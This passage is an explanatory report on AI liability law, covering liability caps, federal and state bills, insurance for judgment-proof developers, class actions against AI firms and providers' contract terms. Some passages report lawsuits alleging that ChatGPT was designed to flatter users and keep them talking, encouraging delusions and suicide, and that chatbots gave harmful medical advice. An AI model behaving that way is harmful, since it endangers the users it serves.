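- **Limited**, so that the developer owes nothing above a cap, as under the Price-Anderson Act.
- **Exclusive**, so that victims can claim only from the developer and not from deployers or other suppliers.

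If an AI agent disabled a regional power grid and caused $50 billion of damage, a developer whose liability was capped at $20 billion would owe that amount without a trial over its testing methods. The electricity company that installed the agent would owe nothing. Victims would lose the other $30 billion unless the government compensated them.

Making one company responsible avoids years of argument over how to divide the blame, and its insurer knows whom to inspect. It also removes much of the electricity company's reason to be careful about what it lets the agent control. Trout accepts this drawback because he thinks developers can usually prevent such accidents at the lowest cost. He describes this view as a growing consensus with many caveats and does not try to prove it.

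His rule would apply only to accidents that mainly hurt people outside the transaction. When a product harms its own buyers, they can switch to a competitor, so the market already punishes the company to some extent. The $2 billion update mostly hurts the provider's customers, so it would probably fall outside the rule.

### Bills in Congress and the states

Since 2025, Congress has had one bill to widen AI developers' liability and another to limit it. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defects in federal court. It would also forbid developers to use contracts that unreasonably limit their liability, which would make it much more useful to the 2,000 deployers than Weil and Arnold's approach.

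Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. In return, developers would have to publish how they tested their models and what the models' limitations are, and they would remain liable for recklessness. Weil and Arnold also use medicine as their example of a field where limits on liability might make sense, though they probably would not consider disclosure enough to justify those limits.

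| Measure | Effect on liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Widens it: federal product liability for AI | Introduced September 2025; apparently not passed |
| RISE Act | Limits it: conditional immunity when professionals use AI | Introduced June 2025; apparently not passed |
| California AB 316 | Widens it slightly: defendants cannot argue that the AI acted on its own | In force since January 2026 |
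| Rhode Island S 358 | Widens it: strict liability for some injuries to people who were not users | Did not pass in 2025 |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | Limits it: a defence for companies that follow a recognised risk framework | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Limits it: a defence in injury suits for certified developers | Stalled in 2025 |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Limits it: a shield against suits over mass casualties and similar disasters | Proposed in 2026; apparently not passed |

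The Texas defence applies only when the state attorney general enforces that act, not in an ordinary injury suit. The Illinois bill would have gone much further, protecting a frontier developer that had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. WIRED reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it.

Any federal bill that has not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. More proposals are likely. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

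### Federal preemption

Most injury law is state law, so Congress could limit liability by overriding state law, which is called preemption. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation, but the Trump administration has continued to press for one. Its March 2026 framework covers both liability protections and preemption, and the administration asked Congress to legislate by the end of the year, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026).

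According to *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* (Tran, 2026), the framework recommends that states not hold developers liable when third parties use their models unlawfully. This is the framework's most important liability proposal. Developers understandably do not want to answer for every criminal among their users. But people who misuse models often cannot pay damages, so if the developer is immune, a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may recover nothing.

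The administration has also opposed a state AI law in court. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. A federal court blocked enforcement within days, after Colorado's attorney general had agreed to pause it, and state lawmakers moved to replace the act with a narrower one. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, counts this as the first win for the department's AI Litigation Task Force. The win had little effect on private lawsuits because only the attorney general could enforce the Colorado act.

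### Anthropic's position

Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework in June that goes against its apparent interest as a likely defendant. The framework would let Congress override state law only in a few areas, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and only after passing a strong federal law. Claims under state statutes and common law (law developed through court decisions) would survive. Complying with the federal rules would not give a company "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability".

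A draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft preserved state common law on liability and that its risk threshold did not absolve companies. He also promised to revise the wording on preemption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quoted the reply in full but was not satisfied with it.

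Cimino's defence mentions common law, whereas the June framework also protected claims under state statutes. The difference could be an omission in a summary. If it isn't, a state could keep its negligence law but might not be able to enforce a new statute like the one proposed in Rhode Island.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject of legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which lists five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace of development. None of them is a liability rule. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?*, nevertheless suggested that the company's position on liability may matter most to insurers.

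### Why a firm that cannot pay takes too little care

Even the strictest rule cannot make a judgment-proof company pay more than it has, and this affects the company's behaviour long before any accident.

Suppose a startup has $500 million of assets and a model with a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of damage. Better testing would cost $50 million and halve the risk, preventing $100 million of expected harm to society, twice its cost. But the startup can never lose more than $500 million, so testing would reduce its own expected loss by only $2.5 million. It will therefore skip the tests, although a company able to pay the full $20 billion would run them.

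Raising the damages does not help, because the startup would still lose only $500 million if a court added another $20 billion in punitive damages. Strict liability may even give the startup slightly less incentive to run the tests than negligence does. Under a negligence rule that required the tests, running them would free the startup from liability and save it an expected $5 million.

The startup will not buy enough insurance voluntarily either. A fair premium for $20 billion of cover would be $200 million a year, but its own expected loss is only $5 million. The rest of the premium would protect other people. This is the main economic argument for compulsory insurance. If the startup had to buy the full cover, and the insurer could see that the $50 million of better testing halved the risk, the premium would fall by $100 million.

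A company with $500 million cannot pay $200 million a year for long, so the requirement might close it. Supporters can answer that a business that cannot afford to insure its risks should not impose them on strangers. The company's competitors would benefit if it closed, which is a reason to be careful about who sets the required amount.

### Whether the large developers could pay $20 billion

Trout tested how serious this problem is for the leading companies by asking which developers a sudden $20 billion bill would bankrupt. He chose that amount because he could find no company with more insurance than that. His figures date from around mid-2025.

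Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, with net assets and yearly revenues in the hundreds of billions. Trout thought smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere would probably fail. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were losing money and owned few assets a creditor could sell. They might have raised the $20 billion from investors, but the investors might also have fled. He considered xAI safer because it had Musk's fortune behind it and a very expensive supercomputer.

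The uncertain cases look much stronger now. Anthropic was worth about $60 billion when Trout wrote. Its stock market debut on November 19, 2026 raised $81 billion (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), on top of the $131 billion it already had in cash. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that investors had committed $122 billion. Both companies have promised very large sums to their computing suppliers, and a disaster could make it hard to raise more money. But a $20 billion judgment alone would probably not bankrupt either.

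Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay was not the main problem with the leading developers' incentives. He worries more about the race for market share and overconfidence. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. This is only an intuition, but the companies' new wealth makes it more plausible for accidents of that size. A $500 billion accident would still leave any of the startups judgment-proof.

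### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Smaller AI companies can run out of money over much smaller claims. Character.AI let people talk to chatbots that played fictional characters, and investors once valued it at more than $1 billion. Families sued the company after the deaths of minors who used its chatbots, and some agreed to settle in January 2026. The company announced its bankruptcy on October 12, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. It is unclear how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy.

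In early December, Character.AI said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of a little over $32 million, subject to court approval. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company and puts injured people behind secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. If the remaining creditors were owed $100 million, they would get about 32 cents on the dollar even if they received the entire bid. A buyer in bankruptcy can usually take the business free of most old claims.

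Much of Character.AI's value had already left the company. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license its technology and hired its founders, and much of that money went to shareholders. The families also sued Google, which gave them a defendant that could pay. Someone harmed by a startup without a rich partner would have to rely on the startup's insurance. A liability insurer generally still has to pay after a customer goes bankrupt, but only up to the coverage limit the customer chose.

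## Whether courts will let people harmed by AI sue providers together

Trout and Friedman both want AI providers to share enormous losses. But if victims cannot sue a provider together, or cannot sue it at all, most of such a loss stays with the victims and their own insurers. A pool of providers then covers a much smaller risk than its backers suppose.

So far the outcome has depended mostly on the kind of harm. Authors whose books Anthropic had pirated won $1.5 billion as a class. Families who blame ChatGPT for a death have brought their cases before one judge, but each family must prove what caused the death. Businesses that lost money in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage seem to have recovered very little in court.

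### The tests for a class action

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 23 sets six tests for a class seeking damages, and *Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how a judge applies them. Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024 for downloading their books from pirate libraries. Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California certified a class in July 2025 and gave his reasons in the *Order on Class Certification* (2025).

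| Test | What the plaintiffs must show | Alsup's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Numerosity | There are too many victims for an ordinary joint suit | Anthropic did not contest it |
| Commonality | At least one important question has the same answer for everyone | Met; he considered it with predominance |
| Typicality | The named plaintiffs' claims resemble the others' | Anthropic did not contest it |
| Adequacy | The named plaintiffs and their lawyers have no serious conflict with the rest | Met, but two writers had to give way to the companies that held their rights |
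| Predominance | The shared questions outweigh the individual ones | Met for books from two pirate libraries, not for a third |
| Superiority | A class action works better than the alternatives | Met, because most owners would otherwise never sue |

Whether a judge allows a class action usually depends on predominance. The judge lists what the plaintiffs have to prove and considers whether the same evidence would prove it for everybody. Anthropic cited medical-device cases in which judges had refused to certify a class because the harm arose "in different individuals in different states by different doctors". Alsup replied that in this case a single company had downloaded and kept all the books.

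Most states have similar rules, and a 2005 law lets defendants move most class actions worth more than $5 million to federal court anyway.

### Class members without a concrete injury

Federal courts can award damages only to people with a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or other serious criminals, but had sent credit reports on only 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court let those 1,853 recover damages for the false entry, but not the other 6,332, because nobody outside the company had seen theirs.

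This could greatly shrink an AI class. If a faulty model labels 100,000 bank customers as fraudsters and the bank acts on 10,000 of the labels, the other 90,000 probably have no federal claim for damages. Some might sue in a state court with looser requirements. The Supreme Court has not settled whether a judge may certify a class that includes uninjured people. It agreed to decide that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in June 2025.

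### Customers who have agreed to arbitrate

Many people who use AI products have agreed not to join a class action. Under a typical clause, a private arbitrator hears each customer's dispute separately. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court stopped states from refusing to enforce these clauses on the ground that they rule out class actions. OpenAI has used them in its terms for American consumers and for businesses. If the provider in the $2 billion example had similar terms, the 2,000 deployers might each need a separate arbitration.

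A customer who has lost $200 will rarely go to arbitration alone. Law firms have responded by filing thousands of arbitration claims at once, which puts pressure on the company because it usually has to pay a fee for each. In 2020 federal judge William Alsup ordered DoorDash to arbitrate with about 5,000 couriers, which meant roughly $9.5 million in fees before any claim was heard. Many companies have since rewritten their arbitration clauses so that arbitrators handle such claims in batches.

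These clauses generally bind only the people who agreed to them. An author whose book was used to train a model has not agreed to them, and neither has a pedestrian hit by an AI-controlled vehicle. Parents who sue over a child's death often have not agreed either, and minors can usually void their contracts.

A company that is not a party to the contract may also struggle to rely on it. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed to force a proposed class suit by ChatGPT users into arbitration. The users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by making it depend on Microsoft's cloud, but the judge dismissed their antitrust claim. A provider can therefore do a lot to limit group suits by its own customers, but suits by people who never agreed to its terms are a greater risk to a pool.

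### Why Anthropic paid $1.5 billion

Before certifying the class, Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but had no right to the pirated copies. The main remaining issues were which books it had taken, who owned them and how much it owed.

Alsup certified a class only for books from two libraries, LibGen and PiLiMi. Their catalogues listed standard book numbers and a hash for each file (a short code computed from its contents), so lawyers could match most files to copyright registrations by computer. A third library, Books3, had much poorer records, with some file names as vague as "math", and he refused to certify a class for it. An AI provider's logs could likewise help identify class members if they showed which customers had received a faulty answer.

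The class also included only owners who had registered their copyrights in time to claim statutory damages. A jury sets these damages within a range chosen by Congress, which normally starts at $750 a work and reaches $150,000 for wilful infringement. Owners therefore did not have to prove how many sales they had lost to the piracy, which would have required a separate inquiry for every book.

Daily Journal's *Judge certifies class against Anthropic for copyright infringement* reported that Anthropic's lawyers called a class unnecessary because these awards are meant to give each individual case "litigation value". Judge Alsup thought few authors could match Anthropic's resources on their own. The company also warned that a class action could ruin it, because $150,000 for each of five million books would be $750 billion. Alsup answered that the appeals court does not let a judge refuse to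 certify a class because the defendant might owe too much.

Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review what it called a rushed decision covering nearly seven million potential claimants, according to Law360's *Anthropic Asks 9th Circ. To Review Authors' Class Cert* (2025). It settled in August 2025, before the court acted. A litigator had told The Recorder in July that the potential damages might soon motivate a settlement, and the possible totals make that plausible. The final list contained 482,460 works, so Anthropic would have owed $362 million at $750 per work and $72 billion at $150,000 per work. The larger amount was more than the company had been worth a few months earlier. An appeal after such a verdict might not have saved it, because a defendant usually has to post a bond to stop the winner from collecting during the appeal.

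The authors also had reasons to settle. A higher court might have found that a multibillion-dollar statutory award violated due process. In another case that June, *Kadrey v. Meta*, a judge in the same district had ruled against 13 authors whose books Meta had downloaded from pirate libraries. Maatman and Riley, in *DMCAR Trend #9*, attribute that result to a lack of evidence that Meta's models had harmed the market for the books. The judge had not certified a class, so Meta's victory bound only those 13 authors. A provider that expects to win may therefore want a class, because the judgment would bind everyone who stays in it.

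Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, and cut the lawyers' fees from the $187.5 million they wanted to about $101.6 million. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). After these fees, about $3,127 is left for each claimed work, which authors often have to share equally with their publishers.

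Class members may still have to wait for their money. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals as of early September. Two came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees. The third, from a class member who objects to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books, could delay payment considerably. Anthropic is also paying in instalments that run until September 2027. The settlement ends only claims about Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, so the same authors can still sue over its models' output.

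### The authors who opted out

Only 350 owners validly opted out in time, and they held 1,802 works, less than 0.4% of the list. About a third of those owners have sued Anthropic separately, according to an earlier post in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* series.

The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors filed first. They complain that class settlements let AI companies dispose of valuable claims cheaply. In June 2026 another 100 authors, estates and publishers filed a joint suit that also names Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Some had missed the deadline to opt out and still needed the court's permission to do so. The plaintiffs combined their claims without forming a class, and each demands a separate jury trial.

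If courts awarded the maximum $150,000 for every opted-out work, Anthropic would owe another $270 million, equal to 18% of the settlement. That is unlikely, but a pool that had helped pay for the settlement might still have to pay more.

### Twelve ChatGPT cases before one judge

On February 3, 2026, a California judge coordinated twelve suits filed against OpenAI in four counties. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) names them the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (JCCP 5431). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without enough safety testing and designed it to flatter users and keep them talking, which encouraged delusions and suicide.

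The lawyers who requested coordination called the suits an emerging mass tort and argued that the shared issues outweighed the individual differences, but nobody asked the judge to certify a class. The cases share a defendant, a product and much of the evidence about its design. But five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Proving that the design was defective would not prove that it caused any particular death.

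OpenAI supported coordination, which spares the company from producing the same documents and witnesses twelve times. Two plaintiffs opposed it, including the father of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents had sued several months before most of the others. He had reason to object, because the order paused every case until a new judge took charge.

Other suits against OpenAI have even less in common:

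- The parents of a woman with epilepsy say ChatGPT designed the schedule on which she reduced her medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.
- A pastor says its advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, as Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reported.
- Families from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, where a shooter killed eight people in February 2026, say OpenAI's safety team had flagged the shooter's account months earlier. Edelson PC (2026), their law firm, filed seven suits in April, and more followed. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

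The Tumbler Ridge victims' cases depend largely on whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police, since nothing ChatGPT told the victims harmed them. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has denied that it had a similar duty, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

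California's procedure also cannot bring in cases from federal courts. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to set aside a suit over a murder-suicide just because a state case concerned the same deaths (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). A federal multidistrict litigation (MDL) could combine the federal injury suits, as one already has for sixteen copyright suits against AI companies.

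None of the coordinated cases appears to have reached a jury. In October Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group, filed three more suits in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. They may wait a long time. In California's coordinated suits over social media addiction, the first verdict took more than three years. It came in March 2026, when a jury awarded one young woman $6 million against Meta and YouTube, and it does not bind the other plaintiffs.

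### Whether a chatbot is a product

Under strict product liability, the families would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless, but the doctrine applies only to products. In the coordinated cases, OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service". The leading decision against this view is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the mother's claims concerned its design features rather than the ideas it expressed. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that courts have disagreed on the same issue in suits against social media companies.

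Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects what its chatbot writes. The judge was not prepared to accept this so early in the case. She also let the mother pursue claims against Google, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. Her decision on Google matters to providers whose models are used in other companies' chatbots.

*Garcia* is a useful but limited precedent. The judge decided only whether the suit could go ahead, her ruling does not bind other courts, and the family agreed to settle in January 2026 before an appeals court could review it. A court that follows it must still decide what counts as a defect. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that developers often cannot trace a model's answer to any particular design choice, which makes it hard to show that a safer design would have prevented the harm.

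### Grok, Workday and people who never chose the product

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X prompted xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real people into sexual images. A woman filed a proposed class action against xAI in a California federal court that January, and three young people from Tennessee filed another in March over sexual images of minors.

The claims over Grok's images are better suited to a class action than those over the ChatGPT deaths. xAI made one decision about what Grok would do with a photograph, and the resulting picture is evidence of the harm. However, the distress and the role of the user who typed the request differ from case to case. A fixed award would avoid part of this problem. Federal law already lets victims of certain child sexual abuse offences claim $150,000 without proving their actual losses, but plaintiffs suing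 xAI would have to show that its conduct fits one of those offences.

Some victims may also have agreed, without realising it, to limits on how they can sue. Anyone with an X account has accepted terms that restrict class actions and require lawsuits to be filed in Texas. When the writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI over images of herself, the company sued her in Texas for breaking those terms.

Job applicants have a separate route, the collective action. Members must choose to join, and the plaintiff does not have to pass Rule 23's tests to notify them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a man over 40 says Workday's screening software discriminated against him when he applied for jobs with its customers. In May 2025 a judge provisionally allowed a nationwide collective action for older applicants. The case is important here because it targets the software's supplier rather than the employers that used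 it.

### Financial losses and the CrowdStrike outage

The outage on July 19, 2024 is the closest real event to the $2 billion update. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud failures, estimated that the outage cost the Fortune 500, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. CyberCube, an analytics firm, put insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Companies had large retentions, and many policies paid nothing for the first several hours of an outage.

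Those who wanted the rest from CrowdStrike faced the economic loss rule, which generally bars people who have lost only money from suing for negligence or under product liability law. They need a bodily injury or damage to property other than the defective product.

Courts have two main reasons for the rule. First, businesses with a contract can decide in advance who will bear a loss, and one side should not escape that bargain by relabelling a breach of contract as negligence. Second, losses among people with no contract can spread almost without limit. When a gas storage site near Los Angeles leaked for months in 2015 and 2016, thousands of residents moved out and local shops lost customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the shops could not sue the gas company in negligence for their lost income.

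The rule has exceptions for fraud and for duties that exist apart from the contract, and these exceptions vary by state. Judges also disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property.

Three groups went to court after the outage:

- **Customers.** Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at $500 million, sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. CrowdStrike argued that the economic loss rule barred Delta's claims and that its contract limited any payment to single-digit millions. In May 2025 a judge let most of the suit proceed, including a claim for gross negligence, because Delta alleged that a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault.
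- **Passengers.** A federal judge in Texas dismissed a proposed class action against CrowdStrike in June 2025. He held that the law deregulating airlines overrode the passengers' state claims. Another judge let passengers pursue Delta for some unpaid refunds.
- **Shareholders.** The same Texas judge dismissed a class action over the fall in CrowdStrike's share price in January 2026. The investors had not shown that the company meant to mislead them about its testing.

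None of the three groups appears to have won a judgment against CrowdStrike. The company gave many customers extra products and more flexible terms, so some got a little compensation without suing. Insurers and customers bore nearly all of the loss, and a pool covering the liability of companies like CrowdStrike would have paid very little.

### The $2 billion update in three versions

The legal result of a faulty update would depend heavily on whom it hurt and how. Each of these versions has a nominal value of $2 billion.

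**Statutory damages.** The update makes the deployers' phone assistants record callers and send the recordings to the provider without permission. California's wiretapping law allows $5,000 for each violation, so 400,000 callers could claim $2 billion. They have a good chance of being certified as a class, since the provider did the same thing to all of them and its logs would identify the calls. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let a similar claim proceed against Google over the AI it supplies to call centres. The provider could argue that some deployers had warned their callers, or that a harmless recording is not a concrete injury. These defences would probably lower the settlement. At a tenth of the $2 billion, it would cost $200 million.

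**Bodily injury.** The update causes pharmacies' chatbots to tell patients the wrong doses, and 2,000 patients are harmed, with losses averaging $1 million each. The economic loss rule does not apply, and most of the patients have no contract with the provider. A court would almost certainly not certify them as a class, because each has a different illness and took a different drug. It would instead coordinate the suits, hold a few test trials and wait for a settlement. If patients with half of the losses could prove that the chatbot caused their harm, the provider would owe $1 billion, probably spread over several years.

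**Lost business.** In the original example, each of 2,000 deployers loses $1 million on mistaken refunds and warranties. The economic loss rule would block most negligence claims, arbitration clauses would keep many deployers from suing together, and the usual contract cap would limit their total recovery to $120 million. A supplier that lost orders because a deployer had to cut spending would probably recover nothing from the provider.

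The last row of the table uses the five-member mutual described earlier, in which the firm at fault pays the first $100 million.

| | Statutory damages | Bodily injury | Lost business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 400,000 callers | 2,000 patients | 2,000 deployers |
| Likely procedure | Class action | Coordinated individual suits | Separate contract claims, often in arbitration |
| Provider owes | $200 million | $1 billion | $120 million |
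| Mutual pays | $100 million | $900 million | $20 million |

The settlement discount and the share of patients who succeed are guesses, and different guesses would greatly change the first two columns. The third column is less speculative because it follows from ordinary contract terms and an old legal rule. It also most resembles the sudden, shared business losses that worry insurers. A mutual built to absorb $2 billion of those losses would be much too large unless deployers found a way around the caps. Delta is trying to do that by claiming gross negligence, so AI providers may learn more about their exposure from its case than from any of the AI suits.

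## Whether deployers will be sued too, and who finally pays

Someone harmed by a faulty model may find it easier to sue the bank, employer or shop that used the model than to sue its provider.

A customer can usually sue a deployer under their contract, so the economic loss rule does not bar her claim. She also doesn't have to explain how the model works. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a passenger who had relied on its chatbot's wrong account of the refund rules, and nobody in the case had to establish who built the chatbot. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" when the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

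Many deployers also have legal duties that they cannot transfer to a supplier. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City can fine employers up to $1,500 a day for each violation of its law on automated hiring tools.

A deployer can usually pay a small claim by itself, but someone with a large claim will probably sue the provider as well, because it has more money. Three cases about ordinary business software give some idea of what happens next.

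### Workday and the employers that used its software

In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued only the software supplier, Workday. Workday argued that discrimination law applies to employers, not to companies that sell them software. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

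More than 15,000 people have now joined the age discrimination claim. On November 10 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability discrimination, which it says could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's main arguments:

- Two different companies built the three features that the applicants challenge, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
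- There is no evidence that the software scored or ranked most of the people who joined.
- Applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. No court has awarded the applicants any money.

The agency theory could eventually make the employers liable too, since a company is usually liable for what its agent does on its behalf. An employer sued this way would claim under its employment practices policy, which Leung and colleagues list among older kinds of insurance that may cover AI losses without explicitly mentioning them.

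Frontier providers are further from the hiring decision than Workday, which designed its product for hiring. An employer that pastes résumés into a general chatbot and asks for the best five has not obviously made OpenAI its agent. Workday's argument about configuration would also help providers, because deployers write their own instructions for a model and choose what data it sees.

### RealPage and the landlords

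RealPage sells software that recommends rents. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters sued it and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The law firm Freshfields describes the renters' theory as a "hub-and-spoke" conspiracy, in which competitors fix prices through a shared supplier instead of talking to each other. Antitrust law lets the renters claim three times their losses.

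In the RealPage rent-fixing case, the landlords who used the software have paid first. On October 15, 2026, the court approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 defendants, and the case continues against others, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action* by Robins Kaplan, the renters' co-lead counsel. Equity Residential agreed to pay $56 million and Rose Associates $1 million, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Landlords Settle Rent-Fixing Claims for $218M*. Greystar, the largest landlord, agreed to pay $50 million to the renters and $7 million to nine states, according to Fortune (2025).

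Angeion Group, the settlement's administrator, does not list RealPage among the settling defendants in *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, so the renters are apparently still suing it. RealPage settled separately with the Justice Department, which required changes to the software but no payment. It may still have to pay fines. According to Law360's *IN RE: Realpage, Inc.*, the judge ruled in July 2026 that five attorneys general could seek fines from RealPage and the landlords, but not damages for residents, because the renters' settlements had already dealt with those claims.

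The RealPage case shows that businesses can owe a great deal for using the same software as their competitors. It has little bearing on defective models, because the software worked as designed and the alleged wrong was an agreement among landlords. Deployers that suffer the same faulty update have not agreed to anything with each other. A closer parallel would be competing retailers that all let one model set their prices.

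### MOVEit and the organisations that trusted it

The MOVEit litigation most resembles the $2 billion update, since a flaw in one supplier's product harmed the customers of thousands of organisations. Progress Software sells MOVEit, a file-transfer tool. In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p began using the flaw to steal data. The security company Emsisoft counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and over 90 million affected people.

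Victims sued both Progress and the organisations that had held their data, and a federal multidistrict litigation in Massachusetts combined the cases. In mid-2025 Judge Allison Burroughs dismissed some claims but let negligence and several others proceed against Progress and four test groups of companies that had used the tool, according to Law360's *IN RE: MOVEit Customer Data Security Breach Litigation*. She found it plausible that direct users of MOVEit had failed to take reasonable measures to protect the data, according to *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025) by Hagens Berman, which represents victims. The users therefore could not get the case dismissed just because someone else had written the flawed code.

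One organisation that used the tool, the National Student Clearinghouse, has settled for $9.95 million. Others have avoided liability for now. In February 2026 Burroughs dismissed every suit filed before August 15, 2023, the day Cl0p published the stolen data, because those plaintiffs could not plausibly connect any harm to the breach (Bloomberg Law's *Judge Tosses All MOVEit Suits Filed Before Cl0p Published Data* (2026)). The following month a plaintiff asked her to give preliminary approval to another class settlement (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiff’s Unopposed Motion for Preliminary Approval* (2026)). The court does not appear to have decided how to divide the blame between Progress and its users.

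If criminals tricked a widely used AI agent into sending out its deployers' customer records, the victims could bring much the same claims against the provider and the deployers as victims did in MOVEit. MOVEit is less useful for predicting claims over mistaken refunds, because courts are more willing to recognise a duty to protect personal data than a duty to protect strangers from financial loss.

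### Caps and indemnities in the providers' contracts

A deployer that has paid its customers will want the provider to reimburse it. According to CSIS, liability caps leave most of the remaining risk with deployers, which pass some of it on to consumers.

The 2025 standard business terms of both OpenAI and Anthropic capped liability at twelve months' fees, excluded indirect losses such as lost profits, and did not promise that the model's answers would be accurate. To recover anything, a deployer therefore has to prove that the provider broke the contract, and a wrong answer alone may not be a breach. Providers revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate their own.

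An indemnity is a promise to pay what someone else owes, usually including their legal costs. In late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offered business customers an indemnity against copyright claims over their models' output. These promises typically have conditions. For example, a customer may lose protection if it switched off the provider's filters or deliberately asked for a copy of someone's work.

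Providers had good reasons to protect customers against copyright claims first. They chose the training data, so customers could not judge the risk, and some would not buy without protection. A provider can also fight one copyright theory on behalf of all its customers, whereas disputes over refunds depend on what each deployer told the chatbot to do.

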